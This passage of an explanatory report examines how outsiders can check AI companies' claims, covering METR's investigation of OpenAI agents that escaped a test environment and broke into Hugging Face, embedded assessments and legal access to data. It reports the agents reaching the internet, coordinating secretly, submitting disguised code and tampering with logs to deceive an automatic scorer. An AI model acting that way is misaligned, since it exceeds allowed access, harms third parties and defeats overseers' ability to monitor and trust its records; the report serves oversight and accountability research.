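The groups could see which clusters Anthropic had removed, but they could not tell whether any conversations were missing from the pool it sampled. Imperial College London's audit tested the privacy of the results but did not test their completeness.

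### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate by reading the agents' logs. The logs came from internal testing rather than customers' use, but outsiders rarely get to work with an AI company's raw logs.

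Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, to examine more data and run more experiments. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026).

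In that week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. A person reading one message per minute would need about seven months of full-time work to read them all, and longer still to read the transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI paid for the tokens, which were worth about $400,000 at API prices.

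Sol's analysis was unreliable. Wijk told reporters that it was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an analysis agent summarised a disguised code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent check, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but were not confident they would have detected it.

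Six days also left little time to check the AI's work by hand. At 15 minutes per transcript, three people working eight hours a day could have read fewer than 600, even if they did nothing else.

Some of the records were unreliable. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to deceive the test's automatic scorer. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand account, says 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed.

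The team also could not test the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. The team therefore could not find out how the model would have behaved under slightly different instructions. The records came mostly from one week, so the team could not establish whether the behaviour was part of a longer pattern.

OpenAI published its own report at the same time. According to The Indian Express, it covers two months in 38 pages, while METR's 91 pages describe a much shorter period in more depth. METR revealed how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret, and OpenAI admitted some of its own failures. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that the models had reached the internet, and that OpenAI accepts it could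 have responded sooner to early signals.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complains that OpenAI mostly confirmed what people already knew and barely examined its own decisions. METR could not fill that gap. The Indian Express writes that the agents operated for two months "without anyone realizing" what they were doing, yet OpenAI says a team noticed their internet access in May. Both could be true if the team didn't know what the agents were using the access for. The records from May might show whether it knew, but they fell outside the period OpenAI had defined.

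OpenAI could redact METR's report. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Other agreements between the two organisations have given readers less information to judge by. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

In another review, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether an important finding is missing.

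METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations.

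| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and flagged behaviours |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers within OpenAI, using Goodfire's own analysis software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
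| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |

These assessments cover training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models, so they would not check a figure about the public, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis.

Apollo's work comes closest to checking records of real use. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. Finding no attempts in the records would be convincing only if the records were complete and the monitors were sensitive enough to catch an attempt.

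Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices from early December. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

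If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can turn to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce has editorial control over its public report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether the redactions affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if the worst behaviour appears in one of those models, Transluce will tell the committee but not the public.

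Under terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

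Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on Apollo's approved list.

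Access to staff matters because an assessor can request a record only if she knows or guesses that it exists. Transluce's list of refused requests will show some gaps, but it won't include records that nobody thought to request. An employee might mention those in conversation. Employees may now be more cautious, though, because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

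OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The short duration is another weakness. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce's six-week assessment will be over by mid-January, although Transluce plans a longer one in early 2027.

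### Checks that need no cooperation

Outsiders can also collect evidence without the developer's permission, and the developer then has no say over publication. But outsiders who do this see much less of the total use.

People who donate their chat histories may delete embarrassing conversations first. The file they donate also usually comes from the developer's export tool, so researchers can't assume it contains everything the company recorded.

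Test accounts avoid the first problem because the researchers write the questions and keep every answer. They can also check the export tool by downloading each account's data and comparing it with their own copy. But test accounts measure how the system responds to chosen questions, not what the public asks. A developer may also close accounts that break its terms of use.

Surveys can supply some of the missing information about the public. Suppose a developer reports that 0.03% of conversations contain dangerous medical advice. Researchers send 1,000 medical questions from test accounts and judge 30 of the answers (3%) dangerous. If a survey suggests that a tenth of conversations are about medicine, the overall rate would be about 0.3%, ten times the developer's figure. The researchers' questions may have been harder than most people's, so this doesn't show who is wrong. But the researchers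 can publish their questions, and outsiders can then press the developer to explain the gap.

The table compares these checks with three of the arrangements that depended on a developer.

| Form of access | Who chooses the sample? | What can outsiders read? | Who can block publication? | Can they find omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Anthropic draws it, the groups choose the questions | Cluster descriptions and counts | Anthropic, on four grounds | Removed clusters, but not missing conversations |
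| METR's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI set the period, METR chose what to examine within it | Transcripts and messages | OpenAI could redact | Partly, by comparing records from that period |
| Transluce's assessment | OpenAI approves the material, Transluce can ask for more | Selected tests, transcripts and raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal models | Only gaps that Transluce knows to ask about |
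| Donated conversations | The donors | Full text | Nobody at the developer | Rarely, because donors can delete first |
| Test accounts | The researchers | Every answer to their own questions | Nobody at the developer | Yes, for their own accounts |
| Surveys | The researchers | What people remember and admit | Nobody at the developer | They can reveal use that the logs exclude |

Researchers can also compare how much each company discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. They disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

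The index rewards companies for disclosing information but does not audit what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, awards a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out of it. By this measure, a company becomes more transparent when it publishes a usage figure, even if nobody outside the company can confirm it.

### What the law can compel

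Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. These may improve safety oversight but do little to verify usage data, because an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models as promised without testing the rates it publishes.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can require developers of general-purpose models to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little of what it finds.

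The EU's Digital Services Act would give outside researchers a more direct route to data. Vetted researchers can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and a national regulator decides whether to approve each request. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or confidential information. Researchers could therefore propose the sample themselves, and the developer would not make the final decision.

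These rules apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search function is large enough, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it over the six months to September 2025. But designating the search function might not give outsiders access to conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Any access would also have to comply with the GDPR.

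Lawsuits are another way to obtain records, as when a court ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million conversations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state may obtain records of the other incidents through the court, but a judge can keep those records confidential.

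OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, in which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

### How much control developers need

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Even a redacted conversation can identify a user, and publishing a security flaw early can help attackers. The review of OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix such flaws before assessors publish them. Companies also fear that assessors will take trade secrets to rivals.

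Outside access is also slow and resource-intensive, as Anthropic found in a pilot with only three partners, all of whom it already knew. Opening the same programme to hundreds of strangers would multiply the work of reviewing questions and results.

Critics reply that these reasons do not justify so much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

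The critics' strongest arguments are about how the sample is chosen and whether redactions are disclosed, and fixing these problems wouldn't require exposing any user's text. Anthropic could let an outside group use a public random number to pick conversations, while still showing the group only clusters. OpenAI could keep a trade secret out of a report but let the assessor say that something is missing, as it has agreed to do with Apollo and Transluce.

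The security argument supports delaying publication more than vetoing it permanently, because publishing a flaw is much less risky once OpenAI has fixed it. Working on site can also reduce the risk of leaks. When assessors reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, they used company devices that never left the building, and company staff accompanied them. With such precautions, a developer can let assessors read more than it would be willing to send them.

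Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an assessor can't forget what she has read. A waiting period before she may work for a competitor would help, and OpenAI's protocols include a section on such "cool off periods". But strict conditions could shrink the small pool of qualified assessors. Assessors who hope to be invited back also have a reason not to antagonise the company, even if it doesn't pay them.
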